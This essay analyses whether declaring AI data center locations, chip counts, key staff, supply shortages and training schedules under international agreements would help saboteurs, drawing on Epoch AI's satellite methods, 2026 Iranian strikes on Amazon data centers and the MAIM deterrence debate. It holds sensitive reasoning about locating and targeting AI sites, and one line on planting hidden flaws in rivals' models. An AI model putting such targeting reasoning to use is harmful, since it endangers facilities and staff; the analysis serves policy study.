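Permit applications are usually more reliable, although companies can change their plans after filing. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. These generators pollute, so American owners normally need an air quality permit. The application shows how many generators the owner plans and how large they are. Some applications also include the address, the owner's name and blueprints. Power companies publish information too, and one American utility released an annotated satellite image of the power supply to a large AI data center.

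Other laws require reports that mostly stay with regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation, time and energy used in training, and to give this information to regulators on request. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ computing operations, so the notice can come before training ends. Under another EU law, owners of all but the smallest data centers must report each center's location, size, and energy and water use every year, but the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

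President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further. It required companies to tell the American government their plans for training the most powerful models, and the location and capacity of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 concentrates on safety. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and allows them to remove details for security reasons. Securities law probably leads companies to reveal more about what AI programs depend on, because listed companies have to describe their main business risks. Nvidia's annual reports name the companies that manufacture its chips and supply its memory.

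A regulator's files might contain several of the facts a saboteur wants, although none of these rules requires a company to publish the address of the building where it is training its next model. Hackers have stolen confidential records from international agencies before.

Staff are often easy to identify. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credits hundreds of people by task, including a group responsible for "training run babysitting". Researchers also sign papers, and their professional profiles online typically give their employer, previous jobs and the city where they live.

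### What satellites add

Epoch AI usually begins with a news story or a company announcement and then looks for the site in overhead images. In one case its researchers knew only which Mississippi county Amazon was building in. They found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in another state. When images are not enough, the researchers use AI tools to search for documents, and a permit often gives the exact address.

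Epoch AI's researchers then estimate how much computing power the site has. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment outside has to match the power used inside. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate the power of the computing equipment from that, and divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the company was buying at the time.

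Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This may be optimistic, since its researchers adjusted the cooling model to fit some of the same sites they used to check it. They have also made larger mistakes. At one Microsoft site, they confused two kinds of cooling equipment and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

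Even rough estimates can be useful. Suppose the 400,000 chips at State A's declared data center need 2 kilowatts each, or 800 megawatts in total. An outside estimate that was off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction would fall between 571 and 1,120 megawatts, which implies 286,000 to 560,000 chips. State B, which feared there were a million chips, would have had good reason to doubt its own figure before it sent any inspectors. But its analysts would first have had to find the site and guess the type of chip correctly.

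The database has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 of the largest American sites. In November 2025 these made up about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an article reposted on Poliverso. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the largest. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and spies could presumably find many more sites.

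Ordinary satellite pictures cannot show what happens indoors. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they don't show the chips or the finished layout, although pictures from the construction period sometimes show where the rows of equipment will go. After a site opens, little changes on the outside, and cars in the parking lot show only that people are at work. Satellites that measure heat may eventually show whether a building is running. A company launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish areas 3.5 meters across. But a building may give off much the same heat whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

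Pictures are also a poor way to find an unknown data center, because many of the buildings look like warehouses. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling equipment outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Smaller data centers may occupy part of an ordinary commercial building. Even when Epoch AI knows a site well, it sometimes cannot tell which AI company is renting the machines.

The two projects agree about most of this, but they are not independent. The Federation's study used Epoch AI's estimates, and the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

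### Is China more secretive than the United States?

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American, even though the database includes smaller sites if they are abroad. Many foreign governments do not put permits online. Electrical substations help analysts recognize American data centers, but in China they are often inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists counts China among the "lower-transparency countries" where satellite monitoring would be most useful.

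Outsiders can still learn a lot. In July 2025 Bloomberg News used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to describe plans for data centers in western China with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The plans did not prove that the chips had arrived. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on what a single Huawei site reveals about China's shortage of computing power.

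Chinese developers have sometimes been more open than American ones about how they train models. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and finished the main stage in less than two months. OpenAI, in its earlier report on GPT-4, did not disclose the hardware or the amount of computation. DeepSeek's figures covered only the final training run and did not show the size of its whole program. American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to be careful about what they disclose about their chips.

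The United States would therefore probably learn more than China would from an exchange of site lists, just as it would have learned more than the Soviet Union from Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal. American spy satellites reduce the difference, but they cannot identify the tenant of a shared building any better than commercial ones can. A Chinese official might reasonably consider an exchange of equally detailed lists a bad deal.

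### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said that two in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the damage interrupted banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). There is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model at these sites.

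Iran's Revolutionary Guard issued its warning to American companies, mentioned earlier, on March 31. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* gives the full list of eighteen names. Most are technology companies, such as Apple, Intel, Meta, Oracle and Palantir, but the bank JP Morgan and the carmaker Tesla are also included. The Guard accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find people to assassinate, and said that from the evening of April 1 it would hit one facility for every assassination in Iran. The list included G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, but not Amazon.

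| Date (2026) | What Iran hit or claimed to hit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| April 2 | Data centers of Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | Dubai denied that there had been any attack there |
| By April 4 | An Oracle building in Dubai | Dubai's government reported minor damage from falling debris |
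| July | Two data centers used by Amazon in Bahrain | Iranian pictures, supported by European satellite images |

The Oracle case is less clear than the Amazon ones. The Guard claimed on April 2 that it had struck an Oracle data center, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai's media office called reports of such an attack "fake news". On April 4 it acknowledged that debris from an intercepted projectile had fallen on a building, but Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026) describes the building as Oracle's office. Where debris lands depends on the interception, so the damage does not show that Iran had located an Oracle data center.

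A June ceasefire collapsed in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The Guard then published sharp satellite pictures of two damaged data centers in Bahrain. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Bloomberg compared them with freely available European images, which supported the claim. ICT Business reports that Bahrain's main telecommunications company ran one of the two buildings and hosted Amazon's equipment there. Iran had evidently connected Amazon with a building that another company operated.

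### How did Iran find the sites?

Nobody has publicly shown how Iran located the data centers, but it had several ways to find them. Leaked military documents described in The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026) indicate that the Guard agreed in 2024 to pay about $37 million for a Chinese-built satellite. Its resolution is about half a meter, roughly ten times finer than that of Iran's best previous military satellite. In March, the Guard used it to photograph American bases before and after attacking them. The Guard also used it to watch a container port, a power and desalination plant and an aluminum smelter. The article does not mention data centers among the places photographed.

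Iran also had people on the ground. In March, Bahrain arrested five suspects whom it accused of photographing important sites and sending their coordinates to the Guard, Arab News reported. Bahrain did not say whether the sites included data centers. *GEOINT in the Iran War*, by Resecurity, a company that sells security services, asserts that Iran compiled lists of data centers from open maps, commercial satellite pictures and possibly insiders. The claim is plausible, because such lists would not have been hard to make, but it is unproven.

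Iran probably hit the two sites in the UAE on purpose. The drones could easily hit a building of that size, and Iran had been striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defense research institute. Iran's target in Bahrain is less certain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says the drone there may have narrowly missed the data center or been aimed at something else.

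RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was using the data centers. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work to another country. Iranian state media claimed that the attacks were meant to identify the data centers' military role. Just Security said it was unclear how bombing them would do that, and the law of war requires an attacker to establish such a role before attacking.

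So when Iran attacked, it knew at least a location and an owner's name, but seemingly not what the machines were doing. That was enough because Iran wanted to hurt a famous American company, frighten investors and disrupt daily life in the Gulf. A government trying to stop a particular training run would have needed to know which building it was running in.

### Lone attackers and small groups

Some attackers without satellites or spies may have only public information. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia and "kill off about 70% of the internet". According to prosecutors, he had collected a list of data center addresses and drawn a map of his target by hand. He had no explosives and was arrested when he tried to get some from an undercover FBI employee. A member of the public had already reported his posts on an online forum. He pleaded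 guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after learning that someone who had been involved with an activist group might intend to harm employees, Wired reported. The location of a company's main offices is basically public, and employees could not make it secret.

These cases suggest that a lone attacker can usually find an address without help, but has more trouble getting weapons and avoiding the police. The cases are a biased sample, because the public mostly hears about people who boasted or got caught. Still, such a person would learn little from a leaked government list about a well-known data center, but might learn a great deal about an unmarked one, since criminals and extremists are much less able than a foreign intelligence service to work out what is inside.

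### The marginal-value test

The harm from a disclosure is how much better an attacker who has read it would do than one with the same weapons, money and skills who has not. If both would choose the same target, attack at the same time and have the same chance of success, the disclosure has no marginal value. The answer depends on who the attackers are, so a government has to repeat the comparison for a rival state, a criminal group and a person acting alone.

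After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials faced a similar question about maps. Some agencies hurriedly removed maps and aerial pictures from their websites in case terrorists used them. Federal mapping agencies then asked RAND to find out which information was really sensitive. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarizes the result.

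The researchers first imagined attacks on a range of American targets and worked out what each attacker would need to know. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites, identified 465 offices and programs that published geographic information, and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe important sites. They asked whether each dataset would be useful to an attacker, and whether the attacker could easily get the same information elsewhere. To answer the second question, they examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities.

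Fewer than 6 percent of the 629 data sets, or at most 37, appeared useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent, or at most six, were both useful and hard to replace, and federal agencies had already stopped publishing those. The researchers found no data set that an attacker would have needed. They had chosen the data most likely to cause trouble, so the share among all federal maps was presumably smaller.

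Baker and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between choosing a target and planning an attack on it. Public information is plentiful for choosing and locating targets, but planning an attack requires recent details of a site's interior, weak points and guards, which are scarce. Attackers are more likely to get these details by watching the site, reading trade journals or talking to people who know that kind of facility.

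The study is a limited guide to AI. It relied on the researchers' judgment of what attackers would want, and it focused more on terrorists than on states. It also covered published maps, whereas an official declaration comes from the owner, who knows things no mapmaker could see. The same two questions still apply, but the answers may be less reassuring.

### Can harmless facts become dangerous together?

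The strongest objection is that *Mapping the Risks*, the full RAND study, excluded new and potentially sensitive information that someone might create by combining data from different sources. Even if each of the 629 data sets was harmless alone, several of them together might not have been.

A case from the same period shows that this was possible. Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, patiently pieced together public sources to map the fiber-optic cables of the United States and the businesses that depended on them. The Washington Post reported in July 2003 that the result alarmed government officials and company executives. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, suggested that Gorman hand in the dissertation, get a grade and then burn it.

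AI makes such searches much faster. Suppose an attacker wants to search 300 local permit databases. At two hours each, a person would need 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. An AI agent that took two minutes for each would finish in ten hours. Epoch AI's researchers, a small team with no access to secret intelligence, already use such tools to find and search permit databases. The change matters most for criminal groups and individuals, who could not have paid analysts to do this work as the Chinese or American government could.

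Combining facts can also make a disclosure that seems vague precise. Suppose a catalogue lists twenty large data centers, any of which might be training a company's next model. An attacker who can strike only once has a 5 percent chance of choosing the right one. If the company then mentions that the training site has its own gas power plant, and satellite pictures show such a plant at only one of the twenty, the chance rises to 100 percent. Without the catalogue, the remark about the power plant would have been almost useless to the attacker.

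When public information is easy to combine, some disclosures help an attacker less, so the argument does not support keeping everything secret. If anyone can compile a good list of large data centers in ten hours, an official list of the same buildings saves an attacker only ten hours. But facts that nobody can see from outside, such as which building is training which model, become more valuable to an attacker once the rest is easy to assemble. A government therefore has to judge a disclosure together with everything already public and everything it has disclosed before. It may have to repeat that judgment a year later, because an entry that was harmless in one declaration could give an attacker the last missing fact in the next.

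### Testing the four kinds of disclosure

Disclosing the location of a very large American data center would tell a rival state almost nothing new, and would not help anyone else much. Disclosing the location of a Chinese site, a small site or a few rented rooms could help an attacker far more, since outsiders have trouble finding those. Official confirmation may also help an attacker who has found a building but is unsure what it is, because a commander might risk a war over a declared data center but not a suspected one. Statements about what a building is used for therefore deserve more caution than its address, even though they go out of date sooner.

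The names of key personnel are often public, but a short list reveals who matters. A frontier developer may employ several thousand people. If a government names twenty of them for inspectors to interview, it helps a recruiter or kidnapper choose targets, even if all twenty have published scientific papers. Such a list becomes more useful to an attacker as companies publish less about who does what. A foreign intelligence service might already have a similar list, but a person with a grievance would not. Someone planning violence would most want home addresses, which no plausible agreement would require.

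Disclosures about supply dependencies vary the most in how much they would help an attacker. Everyone in the industry knows that frontier programs rely on a few makers of advanced chips, so repeating it adds nothing. A statement that a particular site has no spare for a certain component, or that a program has only three months' stock of a part, is much more dangerous. Satellites cannot see this information, companies rarely publish it, and it helps an attacker judge which damage would last. It is the kind of planning detail that Baker and colleagues found to be scarce. Of the four kinds of disclosure, a detailed account of shortages would probably help a hostile state most, unless that state was the supplier and already knew.

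A training schedule is hard to discover from outside. Pictures of a construction site can show roughly when a building will be ready, and companies often hint at when a new model will appear, but neither gives the dates of a training run. The dates therefore easily meet the test's requirement that an attacker couldn't get them elsewhere. They often fail its requirement of usefulness, because the timing of an attack may make little difference if the owner keeps copies of the unfinished model at another site. An owner could also disclose the dates after the run is over, when they would still help a rival check how quickly the program is advancing.

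## Would secrecy make sabotage more or less likely?

The marginal-value test measures how much a disclosure helps someone who has already decided to attack. But a disclosure can also change that decision, as it did in the example where State B's inspectors found fewer chips than B had feared. A government that keeps its sites secret can't calm a rival this way.

### Programs far from AGI and close to it

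Suppose again that State A runs an AI program and State B fears it. B puts the harm it would suffer from losing the race to AGI at 100, in arbitrary units, and the harm it would suffer from attacking at 15. B calculates the expected benefit of an attack by multiplying 100 by the chance that A is about to reach AGI and by the chance that the attack would stop A. B attacks if the result is more than 15.

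If A discloses nothing, B guesses there is a 50 percent chance that A is close to AGI and a 40 percent chance that an attack would work. Full disclosure raises the chance that an attack would work to 60 percent. It also corrects B's guess about whether A is close to AGI, to 10 percent if A is far from it and 90 percent if A is close.

| | A discloses nothing | A discloses everything |
|---|---|---|
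| **A is far from AGI** | An attack is worth 20, so B attacks | An attack is worth 6, so B does not attack |
| **A is close to AGI** | An attack is worth 20, so B attacks | An attack is worth 54, so B attacks with a better chance of success |

With these numbers, A should disclose if it is far from AGI, because even if the disclosure made an attack certain to succeed, the attack would be worth only 10 to B. If A is close to AGI, it should stay silent, because B will attack either way and is more likely to fail without the information.

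However, B can follow the same reasoning. If governments with modest programs always disclose, B will take silence as a sign that AGI is near. An attack on a silent A is then worth 36. As with Saddam's refusals, silence is weaker evidence if A might have another reason to stay silent, such as protecting its companies' trade secrets.

Disclosure is also less reassuring when sabotage does little harm to the saboteur. If a covert cyberattack lowered B's payoff by only 5, B would still sabotage a program that it knew to be far from AGI. And A may not stay far from AGI. If A discloses its sites now and is close to AGI in three years, B will still know where most of them are.

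If A is close to AGI, it can try to change the other numbers. After a full disclosure, B would hold back if A's defenses cut the chance of a successful attack to 15 percent, or if B believed it would lose only 25 by losing the race. Either change makes the attack worth 13.5. A could also threaten to retaliate so severely that B would lose more than 54 by attacking. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses these three options of protection, reassurance and threats in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and warns that they can conflict. A government cannot make its program as safe as possible from attack and also keep it vulnerable to reassure a rival. Threats work poorly if B expects to be able to deny the sabotage.

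### The case for being visible and vulnerable

Political scientists made a general argument for visibility before anyone applied it to AI. Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) studies states that invest in weapons to change the balance of power. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, it can threaten preventive war in time to deter the state from investing, so peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, which says its nuclear program is peaceful and would say so even if it were not.

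In this theory, visibility prevents war because the investing state gives up its plan. That gives a government good reason to disclose if it has no plan to dash for AGI or would abandon one under threat, but little reason if it intends to carry on.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce it first. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it is already the default and want governments to make it more orderly.

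They first argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals and perhaps even undermine their nuclear deterrents, and that no promise of good behavior would satisfy those rivals. They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Finally, they argue that sabotage is feasible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

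Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government disrupts a rival's project before the rival can use superintelligence. It begins with mild sabotage and moves to harsher measures if the rival ignores the warning. Governments would discuss in advance which activities might provoke this. They would also build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agree not to fortify them heavily. Inspections would help attackers distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services.

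Under MAIM, a rival's ability to use disclosures for sabotage helps keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja want each side's projects to be "visible and vulnerable" to the other. They argue that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would invite panic.

The vulnerability of A's program might calm B because it allows B to wait. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the program will become dangerous next year, and that an attack now would certainly work. If B attacks now, it loses 15. If B can wait and attack only if the danger appears, its expected loss is 20 percent of 15, or 3. But if A will have moved the program under a mountain by then, waiting brings a 20 percent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 20, so B does better to attack now.

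### Could a rival recognize the danger in time?

That calculation assumes B would notice when A's program became dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold doubts this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Governments can most easily watch chips, data centers and the amount of computation. Progress also depends on new algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of data, which outsiders can seldom see. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

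Unreliable signs of progress can lead to two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing while China took the lead.

The first mistake could be common even if the sign is fairly good. Imagine 100 large construction programs, 5 of which are dashes for superintelligence. All 5 stockpile chips, but so do 30 of the ordinary ones. A government that attacked whenever it saw a stockpile would attack 35 programs and be wrong about 30 of them. The accurate chip count that a site declaration provides would not prevent any of these errors, because the stockpiles are real.

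Arnold adds that progress may be too fast for governments to interpret and too spread out for them to follow, with at least a dozen American companies and laboratories developing frontier models. Governments could also use the spying that MAIM requires to steal a rival's methods. If each side fears that the other is about to attack because of a mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think talks and verification would reduce errors. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals time to act.

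They are right that secrecy would not solve the problem Arnold describes, since an analyst who knows less will not make fewer mistakes. But their reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Although governments misread each other with or without MAIM, they would act on a misreading more often if they had already prepared the sabotage and come to regard it as legitimate. Three RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier critique, which *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes.

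Governments may be able to show how far their AI programs have advanced without revealing where to attack them. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got. She favors faster development with moderate transparency, in which governments can observe things like published test results and the scale of training. Test results are a better sign of progress than chip counts, and they don't tell a saboteur where a facility is. Kreps admits that a government might put itself at a disadvantage if it disclosed such things while its rival kept quiet. A developer could also withhold the results of its best model. In the same collection, Miles Brundage disputes the benefits of speed, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

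### Protecting the program first

RAND researchers have proposed the main alternative to MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, says that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

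Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programs. He knows that promises would not be enough between countries that trust each other so little, so each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and make its society more resilient. To protect the AI program itself, each would conceal and disperse parts of it, defend and harden sites, and keep spare capacity.

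A second RAND proposal, the AGI Rideout strategy, also borrows from the Cold War. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack is to survive it with enough weapons left to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering whatever weapons a rival's AI makes possible. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, even if the United States loses for a time, rather than to win the race or slow it. A government that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack that rival, so the strategy could reduce the temptation on both sides.

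Unlike secrecy, dispersal still works after the rival has learned the addresses. Suppose A keeps 400,000 chips in one building, and B can make three attacks, each with a 60 percent chance of success. B then has about a 94 percent chance of destroying all the chips. If A spreads the chips equally over ten buildings and B attacks three of them, B destroys 18 percent of the chips on average and never more than 30 percent, even if A gives B a complete list of sites.

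Protection is expensive, though. Mueller points out that a government has to duplicate investment and give up efficiency in advance, and that the delays will seem more serious the more it wants to reach AGI first. An attacker can also target whatever remains unprotected, such as a software supplier or a few researchers on whom ten well-guarded buildings might still depend. And if A disperses its chips without declaring the sites, B will find them harder to count and may fear the worst.

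A government can also try to reduce what its rival expects to lose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The US government could make public promises, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions its AI models follow. These measures would give a saboteur little help, since neither requires the government to say where its data centers are.

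Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a credible promise of restraint. A penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had that power. A sincere government could also change its mind or lose office. They find restraint more promising when rivals are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether it would abuse it. The United States then only has to make rivals somewhat less afraid, enough to keep them from going to war.

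### Does hardening look like preparation for a dash?

A nervous rival may see a buried data center as the first step in a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its program and also refuses demands for transparency and negotiation, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They also warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

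*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing and doubts that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Good network security could therefore make sabotage rarer but the remaining attacks more violent.

The two sides give opposite advice about data centers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney explains that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want remote data centers and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch a project and disrupt it without missiles. Someone who prefers the race should want hardened sites and training spread over several places. The advice for MAIM supporters tends to understate the risk that thieves and criminals could use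 the same weaknesses that let foreign governments in.

Mueller replies that most measures for protecting an AI program add little offensive military power and so need not alarm anyone. That is true of guards and concrete, but a rival may worry less about them than about the program they protect. The better reply is that peaceful owners also have good reasons to harden their sites. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, any large data center near a hostile country had an ordinary reason for stronger walls, and threats of sabotage under MAIM would give every owner another. Hardening by itself is therefore weak evidence of an owner's intentions. Refusing to let anyone see what is inside is stronger evidence, so a government that hardens its sites has more reason to disclose what they are for.

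### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute concerns how likely attacks are in the first place. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who think preventive war unlikely, at the other. Delaney has put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur:

- There is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
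- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these estimates, which are one researcher's guesses, gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome MAIM predicts. They also imply a 42 percent chance of damaging attacks, and so a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. Anyone who accepts the estimates should worry about that 17 percent, because it includes the paths to a major war.

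The first disagreement is over how well rivals can judge progress. Delaney expects China to follow American work closely, since American companies probably cannot keep it out. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might see everything and still be taken by surprise. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that calls for an attack. If he is right, disclosures about progress should usually calm rivals. They would be much more dangerous if an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questioned whether either country could get that far ahead, given that the two were probably only months apart.

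They also disagree about whether attacks would succeed. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders think attacks on a few large data centers and a fragile chip supply would be enough. Sabotage might also work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, and the American military might then distrust its own systems.

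Disclosing a list of sites is most dangerous when B has the weapons for a successful attack but doesn't know where the targets are. The list would help B little if it could never hit enough of them, and B hardly needs the list if it can already enter A's networks whenever it likes.

The last disagreement is about motive. The table above lists fear as the motive. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, thinks governments have less to fear than they suppose, because AGI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. But an attacker may instead be motivated by opportunity. A state that already had AGI might attack to keep its monopoly, as Burdette and Demelash warned, and evidence that a rival was weak would encourage it.

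China may also have no wish to sabotage American AI. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, they would want to steal the models, and wrecking the data centers would hurt their own plans. Secrecy about methods would then matter a great deal, and much more than secrecy about buildings.

That could change in a war that began for other reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that in such a war, either country might attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. An earlier declaration showing that a program was far from AGI would then not protect the program, but the attacker could still use the declaration's list of sites.

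## Can AI agreements reassure rivals without giving them targets?

If a government gives a rival a list of its AI sites while relations are good, the rival will still have the list if relations later worsen. A state considering an AI agreement will therefore want to know how much it would have to list, and whether listing less would satisfy its rival.

### What would states have to reveal?

The most detailed answers come from researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which states would report where their AI chips are, and international inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Operators would also record what the chips were doing. Verifiers would check parts of these records, for instance by rerunning some of the work, until too few unexplained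 chip-hours remained for a secret training run. The 400,000 chips at State A's declared data center supply 864 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified records explain 97 percent of them, the remaining 26 million equal the output of 12,000 chips over the same period.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025; not the Baker who studied public maps) describes six ways to make such checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

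The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check the notice before renting out the computing power. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, would cover the equipment in more detail. The AI equivalent of a nuclear plant's inventory would be a list of all the hardware at a data center, including processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems.

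| What a state would reveal | What a rival could check | Is it targeting information? |
|---|---|---|
| Data center locations | Whether the state has declared all its sites | Yes, especially for small or rented sites |
| Chip counts at each site | How much computing power the state has | Yes, because they show which site matters most |
| Full hardware inventories | Whether the chip counts make sense | Yes, because they show what the site depends on |
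| Notice of training runs | Whether a run breaks a limit | Yes, though the dates often help an attacker little |
| Registries of chip use | Whether chips are free for a secret run | Yes, if they show which site is training a model or when work stopped |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether the chips are there and stay there | Yes, because visitors also see the layout and guards |
| Interviews | Whether staff contradict the declaration | Yes, because they identify people |
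| Test results for models | How advanced the program is | Hardly, because they give no place, date or name |

The checks that states could start soonest tend to reveal the most. Inspections, cameras and interviews need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. Most of the tools that would reveal less need years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing chip hardware that rival states could both rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never.

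Verification would also have to cover the sites that are hardest for outsiders to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may need to watch even fairly small data centers. Eighty sites of that size would hold as many chips as State A's declared site. An agreement that covered only the largest buildings would help a saboteur much less, but a rival would still worry about the smaller sites.

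The confidentiality these proposals promise is mostly protection against the theft of models, data and code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues use the word mainly in this sense. A monitoring device could keep these secret and still reveal where the chips are and how heavily they are used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the trade-off between transparency and security most acute for basic facts such as location and computing capacity.

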